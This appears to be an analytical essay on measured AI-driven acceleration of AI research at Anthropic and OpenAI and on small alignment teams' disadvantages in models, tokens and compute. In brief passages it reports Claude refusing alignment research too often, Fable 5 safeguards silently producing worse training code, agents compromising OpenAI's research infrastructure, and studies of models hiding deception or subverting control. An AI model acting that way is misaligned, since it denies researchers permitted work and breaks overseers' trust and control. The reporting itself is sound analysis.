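The closest outside look at a laboratory so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, without payment. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They had no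 access to Anthropic's unreleased models and relied on the company's records of them.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

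The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

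METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

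Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, the reasons for thinking that AI accounts for most of the current pace. METR could still say where its conclusions depended on material it couldn't show.

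The benchmark graph alone can be explained in other ways. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, so perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training methods a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well.

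Neither comment refutes METR, which saw data the commenters did not and also suspects other causes for the first part of the acceleration. But anyone who uses the figure of 2 should treat it as a highly uncertain judgement by well-informed people.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues in three steps that Anthropic's researchers must be getting an uplift of about 10.

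The first separates algorithms from hardware. A model's capabilities depend on how much compute went into training it, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use that compute. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that better algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress and more training compute for one third, which is the split Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses. If progress doubles while training compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress must have become *s* times faster, where

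(2/3)*s* + 1/3 = 2

so *s* is 2.5. With an even split it would be 3. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step accounts for limited experiment compute. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To double or triple that pace without extra compute, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

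Finally, discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In the past, more researchers and more compute made up for this. When progress speeds up, the easy discoveries run out sooner, but the number of researchers grows at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift has to be about 10, though she says it could plausibly be much higher or lower.

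The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of overall progress. The table applies the first two steps to several such estimates, using the two-thirds split and assuming that discoveries do not get harder.

| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 times | 4.2 |
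| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 |

The top rows are close to the 2.5 that Kwa inferred from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, so the two methods are compatible if the true acceleration is at the low end of METR's range. The weight given to labour matters just as much. Doubling progress requires an uplift of 3.7 if the labour exponent is 0.7, the top of Greenblatt's range, and 21 if it is 0.3, the bottom.

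Cotra's last step is the hardest to test. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after the jump in 2024, when agents could not yet have helped much, then a laboratory can sustain faster progress for a while without increasing help from AI. The uplift would then be closer to 6 than to 10.

In support, Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report an uplift of about 12-fold. The figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, in which people voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also seem to measure speed rather than value, and in METR's survey of technical workers the median speed uplift was well above the value uplift. Staff could be 12 times faster at their current work while the company gets far less than 12 times as much useful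 research from them.

### Estimates from earlier in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing the model's tests and risks) reported a fourfold gain in productivity, based on a staff survey. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely if it meant what he calls serial labour acceleration, for which his best guess was 1.55. The term means how many times faster all employees would have to work, at everything including meetings and thinking, for the company to be as well off without AI as with it. Speeding up all employees by a given factor is worth far more than increasing their number by that factor, because extra people have to divide the work and coordinate.

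Greenblatt's guess for research engineering alone was only slightly higher, at 1.75. He also thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question carefully would put the overall figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He admitted he had little evidence, and complained that the company had said almost nothing about how it ran the survey, including what it asked.

In the same system card, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt calculated that 5.3 would be enough. If METR's later estimate is even roughly right, Anthropic's estimate was much too high, since its employees' votes in October averaged only 12.

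Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited an earlier Anthropic survey about the use of Claude Opus 4.6. In a review dated May 2026, METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this conclusion on other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating it completely.

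Later evidence has mostly superseded the low estimates, but they measure different things and can't all be compared directly. Greenblatt's 1.55 is an uplift to researchers. By his formula, it makes overall progress only about 1.18 times faster, which is the figure to compare with METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the estimates of overall progress rose. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated 1.5 or more, and a later card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7. Some of the final rise to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the graph, so progress didn't necessarily speed up again in those weeks.

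Anthropic's public estimates were also more conservative than its private ones. In August the company publicly put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate only slightly under 2 in the private version of the report and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

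Greenblatt may still have been right about April, since he was judging earlier models and METR's figure averages over a year in which the tools kept improving. But 1.55 is too low an estimate of what a laboratory gained by the autumn, unless one of METR's least favourable analyses is correct.

### Agent hours and finished tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio was below one.

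eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight-hour human day, a ratio of 3.1. The total adds up the running time of all concurrent agents, including those that other agents start. Six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a useful experiment, so the ratio does not measure uplift.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level in August 2026 since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its compute grew a lot over the same period. In January researchers used agents mainly for research and infrastructure code, and by August they also used them heavily for technical help and for monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of agents' work.

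OpenAI announced in the September report that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on 18 November, found that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks of two to four hours unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

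A hypothetical example shows how much this spread matters. Suppose each task takes a researcher three hours by hand, briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 79%, a task takes the researcher 1.1 hours on average, a speedup of about 2.7. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4. At 25% it takes 2.75 hours, a speedup of only about 1.1.

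Writing inference software is one of the agents' weakest areas. Laboratories have to do this work, but a small alignment team would rarely need to, because it can use an API or an existing open-source package. However, a team whose training runs last half an hour gains little from an agent that is good at watching weeks-long runs.

These rates also depend on which jobs researchers hand over. If they delegate harder work as the models improve, the success rate can stay flat or fall while the agents become more useful. In its September analysis, OpenAI had an automatic classifier judge the outcomes and left out sessions with unclear results. Those sessions may well have included more failures than the rest.

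### Why the same agent may help a laboratory more, or less

In a large laboratory, the work of preparing for agents can benefit many people. Suppose it takes 100 hours to write documentation and tools that save each user one hour a week. With 500 users, the time saved matches the time spent after about one working day. With three users, this takes 33 weeks, and the project may have ended by then.

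Falling attendance at OpenAI's internal office hours suggests that such savings are real. Several teams used to hold these sessions for researchers whose experiments had broken. In the September report, OpenAI staff say that coding agents excel at fixing problems with the company's internal research infrastructure. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding office hours and now spends the time improving other systems. The agents therefore save time for both the researcher who would have waited for help and the engineer who would have given it. In a team of three, these are probably the same person, so there is no wait for help that agents could shorten.

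Laboratories can also change the model itself. A company that records which jobs its agents fail at, as OpenAI does, could use those failures to decide what to train the next model on. An outside team that finds the same weakness can only write better instructions or wait for a new release. Outsiders eventually get most of the benefit if the skill is general, such as debugging, but not if it is knowledge of a company's private code.

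Other features of laboratories probably lower the gain. A laboratory's training code likely resembles the huge old projects in METR's first trial, where AI slowed programmers down, more than a month-old repository that an agent can read in full.

Progress on a company's main models also depends on combining many people's work. OpenAI describes a chain in which researchers design an improvement, write evaluations for it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate it into a core training run. A failure at any point can hold up the rest. If an agent cuts the coding for one improvement from ten days to two, but the next training run starts in six weeks, the improvement doesn't reach the model any sooner. Alignment researchers at a laboratory face the same wait when they want to change how the flagship model is trained, while two fellows with a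 small open model can start their run the same day.

Powerful agents also create security problems that slow researchers down. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments, and the processor time allocated to experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2% within a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction delayed people working on Astra but had little effect on the organisation as a whole.

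It is hard to tell from the public evidence whether these advantages outweigh the drawbacks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, which suggests that coordination and training runs are not yet cancelling out the gains. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders don't know which ones come closest to stopping further acceleration.

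### No separate figure for alignment groups

METR's estimate of 2 concerns model capabilities, and OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure, so neither source shows what an alignment group gains. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

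*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, describes how companies could fill this gap. Companies could test agents separately on safety and capabilities research tasks, or survey the staff of both groups about how much AI helps them. Randomised trials would also work but take much more effort. The paper also proposes related measures, such as how researchers divide their time and how many people and how much compute are devoted to each kind of research. No single measure is reliable, so Chan and colleagues want companies to use several together.

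Even with good data on how fast the alignment group works, it would be hard to tell whether safety is keeping up. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that try to hide their misbehaviour. If researchers see less deception in a new model, they may have fixed the problem, or the model may have become better at concealing it.

Companies may not want to publish such figures, since a breakdown of staff and compute would interest competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive ones only with auditors or government officials, or combining them into industry-wide averages. Outside organisations could estimate headcount and compute use from public sources.

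The survey would be the most useful of these measures for small teams. Asking a laboratory's alignment group and several small teams the same few questions in the same month would help show whether the group's uplift is closer to the small teams' uplift or to Cotra's estimate for the whole company.

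## Unequal access to models, tokens and computing power

A laboratory's alignment group could report a larger uplift than a small team simply because it has better agents and more processors, even if both groups are equally good at using them.

### How far public models lag behind internal ones

The clearest dated example of a delay in public access comes from spring 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declared the company's new Mythos model too powerful to make widely available, according to *Mythical monster* (2026), an April magazine article. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. If Fable 5 gave the public roughly what Mythos had given Anthropic's staff, outsiders were behind by nine weeks plus however long the staff had used Mythos before the announcement.

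Some outsiders then lost access to the new model almost immediately. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #173* that the suspension was still in force a week later. Small teams outside the United States therefore risk losing access to a model suddenly, a risk that Anthropic employees in San Francisco do not face.

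By August, Anthropic had a model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to sell. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), though the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so small differences on this test probably don't mean much.

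In November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" can't be converted into a lead in months. But there is public evidence that the internal models are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model.

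Anthropic has also paused launches of new models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The nine weeks in spring and Nardo's forecast of three to six months suggest a lag of two to six months in late 2026. The lag is probably towards the upper end of that range and likely to grow if the pause lasts.

A longer lag widens the gap even if prices fall, because price cuts apply only to models on sale. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, $2,400 of agent work would cost $240 to $480 a year later, but by then the laboratory would be using a better model. The table applies Nardo's formula to the earlier example, in which the speedup from the best internal model doubles every six months.

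| Outsiders' delay | Laboratory's advantage from the delay alone |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 12 months | 4 times |

Cheap tokens can partly make up for an older model. A team with a good way to score results automatically can have a weaker agent try ten times as many methods, but this doesn't help with work that depends on judgement. Open models also limit how far outsiders can fall behind, since a company can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. In 2025, Epoch AI found that frontier performance became available on consumer hardware within a year.

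Anthropic's new waiting period does little to close this gap. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models. The wait does not cover alignment research, so Anthropic's own alignment group could start using the model immediately. Outsiders would gain some time before AI research is fully automated. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that consistently following the 14-day wait would delay that point by a median of about two weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposes as law would delay it by about two months.

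### What it costs to use agents like OpenAI's researchers

In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen puts the top researchers' use at $23,000 a day. For four people working 250 days a year, the median rate comes to

4 × $2,400 × 250 = $2.4 million

and the top rate comes to $23 million.

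These sums would have been far smaller in the spring. The median was $14 a day in late March, according to the investor Tunguz, and OpenAI reported more than $600 a day by mid-August. Emberson finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

| 2026 | Median use per OpenAI researcher per day | Four people for 250 days |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | $14,000 |
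| Mid-August | $600 | $600,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $2.4 million |

In March, almost any funded team could have matched the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents, which was still low. Token prices have fallen since, but much more slowly than use has grown. An index quoted by ITPro fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents on 5 September.

AISI's Alignment Project pays at most £450,000 per project on average, or about $585,000 at $1.30 to the pound. A team of four using models at OpenAI's October median rate would spend that in 61 working days at list price, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models, so this estimate reflects an outside team's costs.

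A small team can do useful work for much less. Suppose four people each keep two agents running for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 16,000 agent-hours. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated for their research agents, this would cost $64,000. OpenAI's agents seem to be far more expensive to run. Its researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day in October. Dividing a median cost by this average running time gives about $53 an hour, though the figure is rough because it combines a median with an average. At that rate, the same hours would cost about $840,000, so a team on a grant has to consider which model it uses for each job and how much text the agent reads.

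A small team probably shouldn't aim to match OpenAI's use, either. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, each person gains the equivalent of two thirds of a colleague. At the $1,200 a day that Chen and colleagues paid researchers, that extra labor would cost $800, a third of the $2,400 list price. The survey question was hypothetical and OpenAI's researchers surely cost more than $1,200 a day, but a small team paying list prices would probably do better to spend part of the $2.4 million on people.

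Heavy use may still have advantages that a small team can't get cheaply. Mink points out that early access gives laboratories time to work out how to use new models, and large budgets let them apply what they learn at scale. A small team that can't afford to leave 20 agents running overnight can't find out which overnight work is worth paying for.

### Which experiments need a cluster

Agents can write the code for a training run, but they can't supply the processors. A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

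operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the two fellows fine-tune a model with seven billion parameters on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. Training on these three million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^17 operations. A rented H200 processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second could do this in about five minutes, though loading the model and testing it would take longer.

Suppose a small team wants to know whether removing stories about deceptive machines from a model's original training data would make it more honest. They would have to train the model from scratch. Training on two trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, or about 58,000 processor-hours, which costs $233,000 at $4 an hour. They would also need to train a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison, bringing the total to about $467,000 for a single seed, or 80% of the average Alignment Project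 grant. Training both models on one processor would take more than 13 years, so they would have to rent hundreds of linked processors.

Memory is another limit. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the quantities used to update them. A seven-billion-parameter model needs about 112 gigabytes, which just fits in the 141 gigabytes of one H200. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes. A machine with eight H200s has 1,128, which leaves too little room for the intermediate results computed from the training data. Another method uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, so a 70-billion-parameter model can fit on two to four processors.

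| Experiment | Hardware the team has to rent |
|---|---|
| Testing how a commercial model behaves through an API | None |
| Fine-tuning a small open model, or studying its internal features | One processor, for minutes or hours |
| Training added weights on a 70-billion-parameter model | Two to four processors |
| Updating all the weights of such a model | More than one eight-processor machine |
| Comparing two sets of original training data for a seven-billion-parameter model | A cluster, for about 117,000 processor-hours in total |
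| Changing how a flagship model is trained | A laboratory's cluster and its unreleased model |

Most of the experiments described so far belong in the first two rows. Small experiments are also respectable research. Africa reports that Anthropic itself is keen on running, for example, ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a large one. The difficulty is finding out afterwards whether a result holds for a large model. Wen and colleagues needed access to Anthropic's training system to discover that their method didn't help Claude Sonnet 4. A team without such access might have published the small-model result and left the question open.

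Agents can reduce the computing an experiment needs, for instance by making a training script faster. Doubling the script's speed would cut the cost of the training data comparison from $467,000 to about $233,000, which is still more than most small teams can afford. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. If so, hardware will account for a growing part of small teams' disadvantage as agents take over the coding.

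### When models refuse alignment work

Alignment researchers often ask AI assistants for things that look suspicious out of context, such as insecure code, jailbreak prompts or a model that lies. Africa, whose team is at AISI, wrote in March 2026 that the institute had internal evidence of Claude refusing alignment research too often. He gives no refusal rate, and newer models may behave differently.

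Fable 5 introduced a different kind of restriction in June. Its safeguards made Claude less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining pipelines or distributed training systems. At first, users received no notice when this happened. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, according to the technology site Noqta.

The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* acknowledges that the safeguards' stated target is narrower than AI research in general, but argues that the line between frontier development and many alignment agendas is unclear. For example, a team comparing two sets of original training data has to build a training pipeline whatever the team's purpose.

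Hidden restrictions are especially harmful in research. If an agent refuses openly, the fellows lose a few minutes and try another model, but if it quietly writes a worse training script, they may conclude that their method doesn't work. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible after a public outcry, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals.

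Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work" and estimated that they affected roughly 0.05% of use. Some teams could be affected much more often than that average. If it means one request in 2,000, and all the affected requests come from the 1% of users who train models, those users would run into the restrictions on one request in 20. A day earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

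An exemption for vetted alignment researchers would help, provided a two-person team could get one as easily as a large institute. Until then, teams can keep a second company's model or an open model ready for requests their usual model refuses. An open model may be weaker, but its owner can't add new restrictions to a copy the team already has.

### Credits, grants and desks inside the laboratories

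Donated API credits can pay for a specific project, as OpenAI's did for Betley and colleagues. A $10,000 credit would cover about four days of agent use at the median OpenAI researcher's rate, but 2,500 hours at Chen and colleagues' $4 an hour. Credits are therefore most valuable to teams that already know how to work cheaply. They can't normally pay for a rented cluster, and they don't give access to unreleased models.

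Outside evaluators can get more access by working inside a laboratory. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Sizov (2026) describes the conditions in a Ukrainian article for InternetUA. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

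This arrangement helps outside scrutiny much more than it helps small teams' research. METR assesses Anthropic's models and safety practices, and nothing in the announced terms lets it use the company's best model for unrelated projects. Anthropic also requires evaluators to be independent, with no equity in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. A team that runs mainly on Anthropic's credits might therefore not qualify as an evaluator.

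OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it agreed to embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether its models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion, according to EconoTimes's *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During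 AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Few small alignment teams could accept such an offer. Six people for four months is two person-years of work, and a team of four would have to abandon its own agenda to provide even part of that. A fellowship at a laboratory is more realistic for an individual. Chen and colleagues used an unreleased model checkpoint through such a fellowship. However, the laboratory decides who gets a place and when access ends.

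### Uneven use even when people can get the tools

Adoption can differ greatly even among people who can buy the same product. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used coding agents more than once a week. The rate was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents, more than twice the rate among tenured professors.

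Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents, and those with typically male names were more than twice as likely as those with typically female names. The difference between men and women remained when comparing researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage. It was slightly larger among people who had already tried AI for research, so lack of exposure to AI can't explain it.

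Social scientists who used agents posted about 75% more working papers than others in their field at the same career stage, but did not submit more papers to journals. Their papers may not have been ready to submit yet, or agents may help more with starting a paper than with finishing one. People who were already productive may also have adopted agents earlier. Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered Claude Max accounts, so the true adoption rate among social scientists was probably below 20%.

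That rate is a poor guide to alignment research, where people study language models for a living and many already used agents daily by early 2026. The age pattern could favour small teams, which often consist of fellows and students. Equal access probably doesn't produce equal use in alignment research either. In the same month, the seven METR staff members' time with Claude Code ranged from 1.3 to 11.3 hours on the days they used it. A funder that gives every small team the same credits should therefore expect very different results, and might get more from giving fewer credits along with help from someone who already uses agents well.
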